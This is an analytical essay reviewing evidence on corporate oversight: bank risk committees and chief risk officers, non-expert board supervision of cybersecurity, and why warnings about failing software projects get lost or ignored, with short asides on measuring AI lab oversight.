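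The group of banks that the law forced to create a committee was also small. In one sample of 61 banks above the $10 billion threshold in 2006, 37 had no risk committee, and some of those created one before the law passed. A study of so few banks could easily miss a moderate benefit. Banks could also choose when to comply before the deadline. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance. Dodd-Frank also contained many other rules, and any that applied from the same size would affect comparisons between banks above and below the threshold. The comparison with banks that already had committees is less exposed to this problem, because the law covered both groups.

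Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, argue that many banks had good reasons not to have a risk committee. A bank that mostly lends to households and small firms can judge its risks largely from its accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A large bank that trades derivatives relies on estimates of future losses, and there are no standard rules for producing them. Checking those estimates takes time and special knowledge, so it makes sense to give the job to a few directors. In 2006, before the financial crisis and the law requiring them, risk committees were more common at large, complex banks and at banks with thinner capital.

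Stulz and colleagues compared large banks that had a risk committee in 2006 with those that did not. They found no significant difference in share price volatility, extreme losses or bad loans during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also followed banks until 2018 and found no significant change in any measure of risk or performance at those that created a committee in 2010 or later, when the law required it.

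The banks that had voluntarily created a risk committee before 2010 did somewhat better. After they set up the committee, their shares lost less on the worst days, although they also varied more overall. These banks had fewer bad loans when more of the committee's members had a background in risk or finance. Bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets when half the members had this background than when none did, a large difference given an average of 0.5%. But among the banks that created a committee only after the law, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses, so adding experts to a committee the bank did not want does not seem to be enough to reduce losses.

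A bank that sets up an expert committee voluntarily is probably becoming more careful in other ways at the same time, so we can't conclude that committees work only when they are voluntary. Stulz and colleagues don't expect a good risk committee always to reduce risk, because a bank that can measure its risks better may reasonably decide to take more of them, as long as shareholders earn enough in return. That standard makes sense for shareholders, but less so for people who would bear part of the loss without sharing in the profit.

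### What the risk committees do with their time

Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 people who chaired risk committees at financial companies, 14 of them at banks, to find out whether these committees merely ratify what management proposes. The chairs described regular direct contact with the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings, and none described a chief executive trying to prevent it. The committees spent an average of 54% of their meeting time on regulators' demands, which left less for risks that regulators hadn't asked about.

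Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees are active monitors. The interviews give fairly good evidence that these chairs received information without going through the chief executive, but less evidence about whether the committees changed decisions. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5, the chairs gave an average of 1.7 for how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy. This figure is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate. The chairs were also describing their own work, and an inattentive chair would be unlikely to volunteer for a two-hour interview.

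Critics of risk committees often cite well-known failures at banks that had them. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012), JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) reports that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all had risk committees that failed to prevent the banks' collapse.

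These cases show little more than that a committee doesn't guarantee safety. By 2014 over 90% of large US banks had a risk committee, so almost any large bank that collapsed in 2023 would have had one. The lawyer Richard Cassin suggests that the other directors probably deferred to the committee. If so, creating a committee could leave fewer people thinking about risk. Stulz and colleagues list the same danger among the drawbacks of risk committees.

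### Evidence for powerful risk managers

A law can make a bank appoint a chief risk officer, but it can't easily make the other executives listen. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure this difference in influence at 72 listed US banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index:

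- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

A statistical method set the index's weights, so the researchers didn't have to decide which facts mattered most. The index seems to capture something that a count of risk officers would miss, because a chief risk officer was present in 81% of the bank-years but was among the five highest-paid executives in only 21%.

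The outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. When the researchers compared banks with one another, an increase of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between banks, went with about 5% lower tail risk. With fixed effects, the reduction was 13%, which would take the average loss on those days from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful but not dramatic improvement.

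Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. This appears to conflict with Stulz and colleagues' finding that risk committees made no visible difference in the same crisis. The studies used different samples and measures, but an obvious explanation is that having a committee matters less than how active it is and how much power risk managers have.

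Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the board's contribution from the risk officer's. In the crisis years, the reductions in tail risk and bad loans came mainly from the two measures of the board committee. Over the longer period, only the risk officer's relative pay was significantly linked to lower tail risk, and with fixed effects neither part was significant by itself. The evidence therefore supports strong risk management as a package but doesn't show how much the directors contributed.

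It is also hard to tell whether strong risk managers make banks cautious or cautious banks hire strong risk managers. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the banks that had suffered the worst losses did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did, and it stayed weaker in later years. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly permanent and affects both the risks it takes and the managers it hires. Fixed effects control for a permanent attitude but not for a change in attitude, as when a frightened board cuts risky business and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

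Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. A change in one bank's attitude should have little effect on what its peers had done years earlier. The index was still linked to lower tail risk, and they conclude that changing attitudes can't explain all of the link. This isn't proof, because banks of similar size may have had other things in common, but it is the best evidence here that oversight of risk can reduce losses. It also favours giving risk managers high rank over just adding a committee.

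### Too few labs for a statistical test

Bank researchers have a large advantage over people who study disasters, because share prices change every day and so provide data even when no bank collapses. Breaches are much rarer than share price changes, with a rate of about 1.5% a year in Frank's data.

Suppose six frontier labs each have a 1.5% chance of a serious failure per year. This illustrative rate comes from data breaches at ordinary companies and may be badly wrong for AI. Over five years, the expected number of failures across all six labs would be less than 0.5, and there would be about a 63% chance of no failures, even if their oversight committees did nothing useful.

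The number of years needed for a proper test follows from a standard formula. Let *p*₁ be the yearly failure rate without a good committee and *p*₂ the rate with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

lab-years. If a good committee halves the rate from 1.53% to 0.765%, the answer is roughly 3,000 lab-years per group. With three labs in each group, the test would take about 1,000 years.

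More frequent failures would make a committee's effect easier to detect, but it would still take decades. If the rate without a good committee were 30% a year, about twenty times higher, and a good committee still halved it, the comparison would need about 120 lab-years from labs with good committees and another 120 from labs without them. Six labs would take 40 years to provide those 240 lab-years, and by then both the committees and the technology would have changed greatly. The labs would also have to be alike in every other important way and equally good at detecting and reporting their failures.

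AI labs make decisions much more often than they have disasters. A lab that reviews fifty models, experiments or safeguards a year could record whether each review changed the plan, and would have 250 cases after five years. Those records wouldn't show whether the reviews reduced losses, but they would be available soon enough to be useful.

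## Can directors oversee a technology they do not understand?

A record of which reviews changed a plan is only useful if the reviewers could tell a good plan from a bad one. Many directors have never worked with the technology they oversee. In *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) concluded that directors without expertise in cybersecurity provide mostly symbolic oversight of it, even when they are diligent and do the same things as experts.

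The researchers interviewed 20 directors. Five had managed cybersecurity themselves, and 17 sat on a committee responsible for cybersecurity at one or more of their companies. The researchers also interviewed seven senior consultants and 11 executives who reported to boards, most of them chief information security officers (CISOs). In three cases, they interviewed both a director and a CISO who reported to that director.

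They also checked 1,000 randomly chosen companies from the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies. All disclosed having a financial expert on the board, but only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity skills or experience. That count used 2019 data, and companies have since disclosed many more such directors. Nili and Shapira (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, counted 25 "cyber" directors in 2016 and 723 in 2022, mostly at S&P 500 companies.

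Much of this increase came from relabelling. Of the 570 cyber directors added between 2019 and 2022, only 199 were new to their boards. Another 348 were counted because their company had added a "cyber" row to its published table of directors' skills, and the other 23 because a director newly claimed the skill in an existing row. Real experience seems to be much rarer. Jeffrey Proudfoot and Stuart Madnick (Harvard Business Review, 2026) cite a study of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees at 62 firms. Only 16 had relevant practical experience, and one had a formal education in the subject.

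### How the security chief comes to set the terms

Fama and Jensen's theory of the board assumes that directors can judge what managers propose. Lowry and colleagues compare it with institutional theory, which predicts that organisations unsure how to reach a goal will copy whatever regulators, professional bodies and similar organisations treat as proper. Copying is often sensible, but a practice can spread this way even if it doesn't work for those who adopt it.

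The directors in the study took cybersecurity seriously, and half of them worried that one of their companies would suffer the next famous breach. They were less sure what good oversight looked like, so they took advice from regulators, other boards and the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), which trains directors. The usual advice is to hear regularly from the security chief and ask questions, and their boards did both.

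Most of the experts Lowry and colleagues interviewed thought that non-expert boards asked weak questions. These boards typically asked "How are we doing?" or, after a breach in the news, whether the same thing could happen to them. One expert director called security chiefs' briefings to such boards a "dialogue of the deaf." Some directors relied on lists of recommended questions. A good list can supply the first question, but one consultant said the valuable ones are the second, third and fourth, which depend on the security chief's answers. A director who can't follow the first answer can't work out what to ask next.

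Boards then turn to the security chief for help, and nearly all the security chiefs described trying to teach their directors. Some of this was basic training, which seems harmless, but security chiefs also told boards what a good security programme looks like, how strong the company's security should be, which kind of audit to order and what to expect in reports. In an interview quoted in Lowry and colleagues' appendix, one security chief described finding an article on the top ten questions for boards to ask, writing out the answers and giving them to the directors before they had asked anything.

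Lowry and colleagues call this "circular governance", in which the person being supervised helps choose the standard and then supplies the evidence of having met it. This can happen without dishonesty, but it makes dishonesty hard to catch. One security chief recalled a former boss who always wanted board presentations to show performance in the best possible light, although the work was going less smoothly than the board was told.

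Most non-expert directors thought security chiefs were unlikely or unable to mislead them. In a survey of another 33 security chiefs, the median estimate was that 40% of security chiefs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The exact figure is unreliable because only 2% of those invited replied, and they were guessing about other people.

### The same activity with and without an expert

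Two directors in the study took on work that their boards had not required. The first, a chief information officer at another company, thought the board needed a more structured view of the company's security and suggested an independent review. The other directors asked what she was worried about, and she replied that she couldn't know until someone had looked. The company's security chief called her intervention a useful "kick in the ass" and said that without her the company would not have commissioned the review or started measuring the maturity of its security programme.

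The second director had no security background but volunteered to meet regularly with the company's chief information officer and security chief to go through security problems in detail. The director found the subject overwhelming. The chief information officer described the meetings as three or four hours of training for the director, which took up the executives' time without improving security.

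Both directors were conscientious and looked closely at the security programme, but only the first could compare it with others she had known and notice what was missing. The second had to rely on the executives' own explanation. At another company, an expert director questioned the security chief and found that the chief focused on keeping intruders out and did not plan for those who got in. The company replaced the chief, and the director doubted that the board would have done so otherwise.

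These cases are evidence that an expert changed decisions. The account of the independent review is especially useful because it comes from the person being supervised, who had little to gain by admitting that the programme had needed prompting. But the study does not show whether any of the changes prevented a breach.

### Why non-experts may not notice

A director can't easily tell that a question was weak without knowing what a better one would have uncovered. Non-experts can still check whether they followed accepted practice, and they usually did. One non-expert director was proud that the board asked "the right questions" and heard from the right people. Another, who had served alongside an expert, saw no real difference between the expert's questions and anyone else's.

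Experience doesn't reliably correct this impression, because serious breaches are rare. In one interview, a non-expert director invited the company's security chief to join. Asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director said, "I don't see how it would." The security chief disagreed and said an expert would make oversight deeper and more structured.

Earlier research mostly attributed symbolic oversight to powerful chief executives, friendships between directors and managers, or boards that wanted to look careful without doing the work. None of these explanations fits well here, since security chiefs have fairly little power among senior executives and the directors seemed sincere. If Lowry and colleagues are right, threatening directors with lawsuits will not help much, because directors who already believe they are doing a good job would probably respond by holding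 more of the same meetings.

### Do experts overrate expertise?

People who have spent a career in security have an obvious reason to think that boards need people like them, and directors who haven't have an equally obvious reason to disagree. The answers divide along these lines:

| Group | Said expertise substantially affects directors' questions | Said effective oversight needs expertise |
|---|---|---|
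| Non-expert directors | 3 of 13 | 5 of 15 |
| Expert directors | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Executives and consultants | 12 of 13 | 12 of 16 |

Lowry and colleagues accept that self-serving bias is possible and "perhaps even likely". Interviewing executives and consultants helps less than it appears to, because they are security experts too. Consultants sell advice to boards that lack expertise. A security chief with an expert on the board faces harder questions, but also gains an ally when asking for money. Many interviewees were also introduced by earlier ones, which may have brought in people with similar views.

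The third of non-experts who disagreed with their own group, and thought that effective oversight needs expertise, are therefore more persuasive. They had no professional reason to flatter experts. One called an expert colleague's contributions "a godsend", and another said that a more experienced director asked better questions because he knew where the hidden hazards were. But they were few, and they too were judging the quality of a discussion without any way to measure its results.

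Part of the main finding is also true by definition, because directors who can't understand the evidence can't judge it independently. The interviews add a convincing account of how this happens and why directors may miss it. The study did not measure breaches, so it can't show whether companies with expert directors suffer less harm.

### Technical expertise and breaches

Other researchers have looked for this link in breach records. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* has the broadest result for executives. Its result for chief executives reversed an earlier finding by the same researchers. It linked finance chiefs' IT expertise to fewer reported breaches. Firms with a chief information officer in the top management team had fewer reported breaches of every type examined.

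Even if all these links are causal, they concern the company's executives. An executive with IT expertise can hire better staff or fix a weak system directly, while a director usually has to persuade someone else to do it. The study therefore supports having IT expertise among executives, which few people dispute, but provides little evidence on whether the board needs it too.

*The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) comes a little closer to showing whether directors need to understand the technology they oversee. It covers Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 and measures the board's ties to technology firms through directors who sat on both boards. These ties and chief executives' IT experience each reduced the likelihood of a breach more at the larger companies than at the smaller ones, and the two were more effective together.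 But someone can sit on a technology firm's board without knowing how to assess a security programme.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* compares breaches with the share of directors who had an IT-related degree, using 22,106 firm-years at US public companies from 2010 to 2021. Companies with a higher share had significantly fewer incidents involving phishing, wrongly configured systems or unauthorised access. The share had no significant link with malware or with the total number of breaches. The proposed explanation is that these directors encourage staff to be more careful, which helps most against attacks that exploit human error.

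This is plausible, but the numbers behind it are tiny. On average, only 0.1% of directors had an IT degree. If boards have about ten members, that is one such director in roughly 1% of firm-years, or about 220 firm-years in all. Multiplying by the average yearly rate of each type of incident gives the number to expect if these directors made no difference:

- phishing: 220 × 0.3% ≈ 0.7
- wrongly configured systems: 220 × 0.2% ≈ 0.4
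- unauthorised access: 220 × 0.4% ≈ 0.9

The expected total is about two incidents. Before adjusting for company size and other differences, the study's estimates are close to what it would have found if the companies with these directors had reported none. For example, having one IT graduate on a board of ten was associated with a phishing rate 0.28 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 0.3%. If the expected number is two, the chance of seeing none is about 14%, so luck could easily explain the result. The study reports much stronger statistical significance, but standard tests can be unreliable when a group is so small and has almost no incidents.

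The study also found that companies with more IT graduates on the board had fewer customer records exposed. But it counted companies with no breach as having zero records exposed, so the result may only reflect that companies with more IT graduates on the board reported fewer incidents of some types, not that their breaches were smaller.

An IT degree is also a poor measure of the expertise Lowry and colleagues meant. Their experts had managed security, and some warned that general technology experience is no substitute. A director who studied computing in the 1980s and then spent thirty years in sales would count as an expert in the breach study but not in the interview study. The breach records therefore can't show whether the interviewees were right.

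### The case for general judgment

Boards oversee many subjects that most of their members have never practised, including law, tax and drug development. Several non-expert directors told Lowry and colleagues that broad experience matters more than technical depth. One said, "we're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business." Others said that a former security chief might contribute little to the rest of the board's work, and that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be one today.

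Proudfoot and Madnick reach a similar conclusion after interviewing more than 75 directors and executives who deal with boards. They agree that boards lack cybersecurity expertise but think adding experts to the board is the wrong remedy. In Harvard Business Review, they advise boards to focus on choosing and supervising good security executives, with help from outside consultants. Directors have often hired and fired senior people, and they can watch how a security chief performs in a simulated attack.

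Simulated attacks are useful because even a non-expert can see when nobody knows who is allowed to shut down a system. They are less useful for finding weaknesses that the exercise didn't include. Directors also need some way to tell whether a candidate for security chief is competent or just persuasive. A consultant told Lowry and colleagues about security chiefs who had used charm to reassure boards when things were going badly.

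Expert interviewees similarly objected that a board that can't judge its security chief may also struggle to choose a consultant, decide what the consultant should examine, or assess the work. This is a real problem, but a consultant who works for the board at least gives it a second source of information. In the best success story from the interviews, the expert's contribution was to see that the company needed an outside review. A board could get part of that benefit by ordering a review every two years, whether or not anyone is worried.

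A single expert can also make the other directors less careful. One security executive thought it was an advantage that the other directors could turn to their expert for a thumbs up after the security chief left the room. If they do that every time, one person provides all the board's oversight. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have the same weakness if its members left every technical question to one AI researcher.

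The best evidence on this danger comes from banks. *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016) summarises John Almandoz and András Tilcsik's study of 1,307 community banks from 1996 to 2012. Overall, they found no clear relationship between the share of bankers on a board and the bank's survival. But among banks that were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing strong local competition, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail. Interviews suggested that bankers were overconfident and set in their ways, and that other directors respected them too much to argue.

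This is a good reason not to fill a board with people from one profession, particularly when the business is changing quickly, but a weaker reason to have no expert at all. Most of the banks had at least two bankers among about ten directors, while most companies in Lowry and colleagues' count disclosed no director with cybersecurity experience. Bankers on a bank's board may also share their industry's enthusiasm for lending, whereas security specialists have usually spent their careers looking for what could go wrong.

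In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, Lowry and colleagues recommend only that companies with greater exposure to cyber risk consider appointing an expert. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, because their study did not compare the value of a security expert with that of another person who might have taken the board seat.

### Why the US regulator dropped its disclosure rule

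In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that public companies disclose which of their directors, if any, had expertise in cybersecurity. The proposal would not have required companies to appoint a director with that expertise. Lowry and colleagues sorted 191 letters to the SEC about its wider cybersecurity proposals. Of the 83 that discussed directors' expertise, 27 supported disclosure, 48 opposed it and eight took another position.

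Supporters included the Council of Institutional Investors, which thought the information would help shareholders vote. Opponents expected investors to treat a company without an expert as careless, so the disclosure rule would in practice require companies to have one. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange doubted there were enough suitable people for nearly 9,000 companies and thought smaller companies would lose the competition for them. According to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2023), some opponents also argued that cyber risk is not fundamentally different from other risks that directors assess without technical training.

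The SEC dropped the requirement in July 2023, when it approved the rest of the rules by three votes to two. IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023) quotes the SEC, which said it had been persuaded that good security is designed and run mainly by managers, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy "often effectively oversee management's efforts" without being specialists. The final rules still require companies to describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what expertise their managers have.

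The SEC may be right that broad skills are often enough, but its explanation is close to what the non-expert directors said about themselves, and the interviews give reasons to doubt such self-assessments. The objections about cost and the shortage of candidates are stronger, because they hold even if expertise is valuable. Investors might not have learned much from disclosure anyway, since companies had already relabelled many directors as cyber directors by adding a row to a table. Strict criteria would have made relabelling harder but worsened the shortage.

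New York State's financial regulator took a different approach in the same year. Lowry and colleagues report that its rules require boards to have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity to oversee it. Boards therefore don't need a designated expert, but someone has to decide how much understanding is sufficient. If boards decide this themselves, many non-expert directors will sincerely believe that they already comply.

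## Why do warnings fail to reach the committee?

Most of what directors hear comes through managers. The security chiefs who thought many of their peers filter reports to the board were describing a problem that researchers have studied for longer in software projects. The main findings of that research are that people withhold or soften bad news (the "mum effect") and that decision-makers who do receive it often continue with the project anyway (the "deaf effect").

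Mark Keil, an information systems professor at Georgia State University, wrote or co-wrote most of the studies. As a result, they build on one another well, but a mistaken assumption in one could easily affect the others.

### Who keeps quiet

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) ran an experiment on people's reluctance to report that a project is in trouble, varying, among other things, how much damage would follow if the participant said nothing. A later experiment repeated theirs almost exactly and confirmed that people who think bad news ought to be reported feel more responsible for reporting it. But people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command in the original experiment, and more reluctant in the repeat.

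*'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* also relied on a controlled experiment. Experiments can separate causes that occur together in a real company, but participants can't lose their jobs for answering honestly, and the fear of losing a job is a large part of what this research is meant to explain.

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises 14 experiments, surveys and interview studies. People were less likely to report a problem when they thought it was their own fault rather than, say, a contractor's. They were also less likely to report it when they thought there was still time to fix it, which is when a warning is most useful to a committee. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, ambitious people and risk-takers were more likely to misreport. Employees were less likely to misreport in workplaces that stuck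 strictly to rules or professional codes than in workplaces that tolerated self-interest.

Anandasivam and Premm report on a survey of 91 people who worked on government systems. The respondents were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important or short of controls. A board has most reason to follow large and important projects, but the reports it gets on them may be among the least reliable.

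### How many status reports are wrong?

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied 56 experienced software project managers in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, these managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. So more than 40% of reports made a project look better than it was, and fewer than 20% made it look worse. A committee therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every project is a little worse than its report.

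A survey of 561 project managers linked optimistic bias in reporting to worse project performance. The managers supplied the data on both their reporting and their results, a weakness shared by most surveys of steering groups.

Kaufmann (2022), in *Supporting organizational adaptation through successful strategic and operational project portfolio management*, had much better data and got a different answer. The study covers 46,474 monthly reports on 1,229 real projects that one company carried out for its customers. In each report, the project manager rated the project green, amber or red. Kaufmann used each project's size, age, expected profit margin and other figures to predict which colour an average manager would choose. The prediction matched the actual colour in 68% of reports. Managers chose a worse colour than predicted in 18% and a better one in 13.5%, so they were more often unusually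 pessimistic than unusually optimistic.

After adjusting for the project's condition, Kaufmann also found that the expected final margin was about three percentage points higher three months after an optimistic report than after a neutral one. Completed projects with more optimistic reports tended to have higher final margins too. Kaufmann and Kock (2023) later published the research in a project management journal as *The performance effects of optimistic and pessimistic project status reporting behavior*.

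Kaufmann suggests that a manager who reports green may avoid interference from a steering committee that knows less about the project, or may receive more resources. Either explanation would cast some doubt on the view that committees improve projects. But a manager who reports green when the figures suggest red may know something that is not in the figures, such as that the customer has just agreed to a later deadline. In that case the report is accurate and the better margin is to be expected.

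The study is good evidence against the simple claim that optimistic reports lead to worse results. It is weaker evidence about how often managers hide bad news, because it compares each manager with the average manager at the same company. If every manager at a company reported amber when the project was red, the method would count them all as neutral.

### Auditors who report trouble, and auditors who don't

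Auditors ought to find it easier than project staff to report a failing project, since checking is their job. *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) cites a survey in which auditors mostly agreed that detecting and reporting such projects was part of their role, with an average rating of 4.13 out of 5. Keil also interviewed 42 auditors by telephone about projects they knew, and asked roughly 30 of the auditors whether anyone had raised the alarm.

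Many had been unwilling to report trouble. One said it would be "career suicide" to tell an executive vice president that a project he had championed for years was worthless. Another had done so once before, ended up unemployed, and was not going to risk it again with a house and a family.

Those who spoke up had mixed results. One audit manager feared that a new system could crash the company's core business and told the board, which cancelled the project. The manager credited the audit director's support and the executives' trust in the audit group. Another auditor tried to explain how serious a project's problems were, but thought the executives didn't believe the warning because the head of IT, the operations manager and the project manager were all telling them something different. In several cases an outside auditor or consultant raised the alarm, and one such team told the company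 it would leave unless things changed.

These accounts explain how warnings get lost but can't show how often it happens. Keil chose the interviewees from 75 auditors who had volunteered, and stopped once further interviews added nothing new. The interviewees were also recalling old disputes in which they believed they had been right.

### What makes reports more honest?

Whether warnings reach the committee seems to depend most on trust. When researchers asked members of a project managers' association about a hypothetical failing project, trust in their supervisor had the strongest effect on their willingness to expose it. Another survey asked project managers how they had reported on a recent real project, and those with less trust in the executive in charge had misreported more.

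Putting a powerful executive in charge appears to make reports less honest. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* notes that project managers have heard for more than two decades that every major project needs a senior sponsor to win it resources and attention. But managers slanted their reports more when the executive had more power over their careers, and they were less willing to be truthful about a project that was a senior manager's personal idea. The single accountable executive that PRINCE2 prescribes could therefore be making decisions based on less honest reports.

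Tougher auditing can also backfire. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found that some project teams considered their auditors' scrutiny unfair and useless, and responded with defensive reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and examined the projects more closely, which made the teams more defensive. This is consistent with the survey that found more bias on projects without controls, since a company can have too little checking or the wrong kind. Reverse causation is also possible, because auditors may press hardest on teams that already have something to hide.

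The MIT Sloan article advises executives to ask people at several levels about a project and to be candid with their own staff. It also suggests that project managers report to a project management office as well as to the sponsor, so that they can tell someone who has less power over them. These measures are sensible, but the article describes no trial in which a company adopted one of them and researchers checked whether its reports became more accurate.

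### A warning that has to pass four managers

A board can miss most warnings even when every manager passes most of them on. Suppose an engineer's warning has to go through four layers of management, and each layer passes it on with probability 0.8. The warning reaches the board with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With two layers, the probability would be 0.64.

Suppose the company adds a separate channel that works half the time, such as an auditor who reports straight to the board. If the two routes fail independently, the board hears nothing with probability 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30. The chance that it hears the warning therefore rises from 0.41 to about 0.70.

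The gain depends on independence, which a shared fear of dismissal would remove. An engineer who is afraid to tell a manager may be just as afraid to tell an auditor. Suppose half of all warnings are routine and the other half could cost someone their job:

| Route | Routine warnings that arrive | Risky warnings that arrive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers of management | 80% | 2% | 41% |
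| Separate channel | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| At least one of the two | 98% | 12% | 55% |

Each route still delivers the same share of warnings on average, but together they now deliver 55% of warnings instead of 70%. The board hears almost every routine warning but misses 88% of the risky ones. It might still feel well informed, because it would receive plenty of bad news.

Both routes can also fail together for reasons other than fear. An auditor who relies on the project manager's status reports will miss whatever the manager leaves out. If both routes end with one executive who decides what the board sees, the board will miss whatever that executive leaves out. Auditors told Keil that someone who reports to the person running the project isn't independent enough to criticise it.

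Shared attitudes have the opposite effect within the management chain. If all four managers judge warnings the same way, a warning that gets past one will usually get past the others, and its chance of arriving rises from 0.41 towards 0.8. A company therefore benefits when the managers in the chain agree about what the board should hear, and when the separate channel has different information and different reasons to stay silent.

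### When the committee knows and continues

Even if a warning reaches the committee, the committee may not act on it. Escalation of commitment means continuing to put money and effort into a course of action despite signs that it is failing. *Pulling the plug* (Keil, 1995) uses the idea to explain why some IT projects keep using resources without reaching their objective.

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, tried to measure how common escalation is. They sent questionnaires to 2,231 US auditors and received 579 replies. They counted any troubled project that kept receiving resources even though the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected, whether or not the decision-maker knew about the trouble. This definition is broader than the usual one. Under it, experienced auditors estimated that 30% to 40% of projects escalate. Escalation lasted 21 months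 on average.

Only 23% of the escalated projects ended as completed and successful, compared with 84% of the others. Much of this gap follows from the instructions, because the researchers had asked the comparison group to describe a completed project that had gone smoothly. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that continuing is harmful than it appears. A fairer test would compare troubled projects that continued with equally troubled ones that stopped. Since 23% of the escalated projects did succeed, a committee that overrules its auditors is sometimes right, although some of these projects may have succeeded because someone eventually redirected them.

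The survey also compared several explanations for escalation. An odds ratio of 4 means that the odds that a project was escalated were four times as high when the auditor saw the behaviour as when the auditor did not.

| Explanation | What the auditor saw in the main decision-maker | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the finish | Arguing that the project had come too far, or was too near the end, to stop | 21.3 |
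| Hidden information | Concealing or distorting bad news in reports to superiors | 7.3 |
| Money already spent | Citing past investment as a reason to continue | 4.2 |
| Saving face | Being closely identified with the project, or likely to look bad if it ended | 3.6 |

Closeness to the finish is a plausible cause, because it is hard to see how much of a piece of software remains to be written. Keil and colleagues describe projects that staff reported as 90% complete for half of their duration. But the ratio of 21 is probably too high. Someone has to suggest stopping a project before people argue that it is too close to the end to stop, and that would rarely happen on a project that was going smoothly. The auditors were also guessing at other people's motives after the event. Keil and colleagues acknowledge this and the risk of faulty memory, and they do not claim that one theory is better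 than the others.

### A committee that voted to carry on

*Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) looks more closely at a committee that received the bad news. A European bank, called EuroBank in the paper, was replacing its system for payments and transfers. The paper divides what happened into three phases.

In the first phase, "drifting", people on the project never resolved their disagreement about what they were building. The project manager reported bad news at several consecutive steering committee meetings. After nine months, the schedule had grown from three years to six, and the expected cost was 60% over budget.

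The committee then began "treating symptoms". It asked for better reporting and replaced the project manager, but it did not address the disagreement about the project's purpose. After 18 months, the committee and the bank's top managers approved a new plan that exceeded the original budget by 120%.

The last phase was "rationalizing continuation". Two outside reviews had criticised how the project was run, and committee members were openly asking whether it should go on. The committee held a full-day meeting to consider alternatives. Experts from the IT department explained why the worst was over and why every alternative was riskier. At a follow-up meeting, members voted individually, and all voted to continue.

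This committee was active by most of the usual signs. It received accurate bad news, asked hard questions, commissioned more work and debated whether to stop. But it relied on the IT department to evaluate alternatives to the department's own project, much as boards without expertise rely on the security chief they supervise.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had a similar experience with a new database. A state oversight office criticised the department for inaccurate status reports and for going ahead without approval, then approved a revised report and the purchase of $11.9 million of computers. When Frank Zolin took over the department soon afterwards, junior staff and the head of the data centre warned him that the project was in trouble, but the people managing it told him it was on schedule. He kept the project going for more than two years. He later said that spending another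 million dollars to save a $45 million investment had seemed a good bet, and that he had probably made that bet "three or four times".

Keil and Mähring built their three phases from the EuroBank case and then applied them to California. The phases fit both cases well, but researchers who know that a project got into trouble can usually find early signs of it. A successful project may also have had a vague purpose and a few hasty repairs in its first year, but nobody would write a case study about those problems.

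### What made them stop

Both projects changed course for reasons other than another critical report. In California, the contractors' new plan would cost $185 million, more than six times the original estimate of $29 million. Politicians were already angry about the spending, and Zolin decided that the criticism for ending the project would be easier to bear than the cost of continuing. The state had spent at least $49.4 million by then.

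At EuroBank, the expected cost rose to more than three times the original budget. The incoming chief executive was pressing the IT director to cut costs, and the director surprised the committee by proposing to cancel the project. The case for continuing had come from the director's own department, so it collapsed. The committee could not agree, and the new chief executive took over the decision. He held a hearing, halted regular work for a month and cut every nonessential function. The bank eventually got a reliable system.

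EuroBank differed most clearly from the California project in that it stopped work while it reconsidered, so the old plan would no longer continue by default. It probably also helped that the new chief executive had not voted for that plan, though Zolin had not started the California project either and still spent years trying to rescue it.

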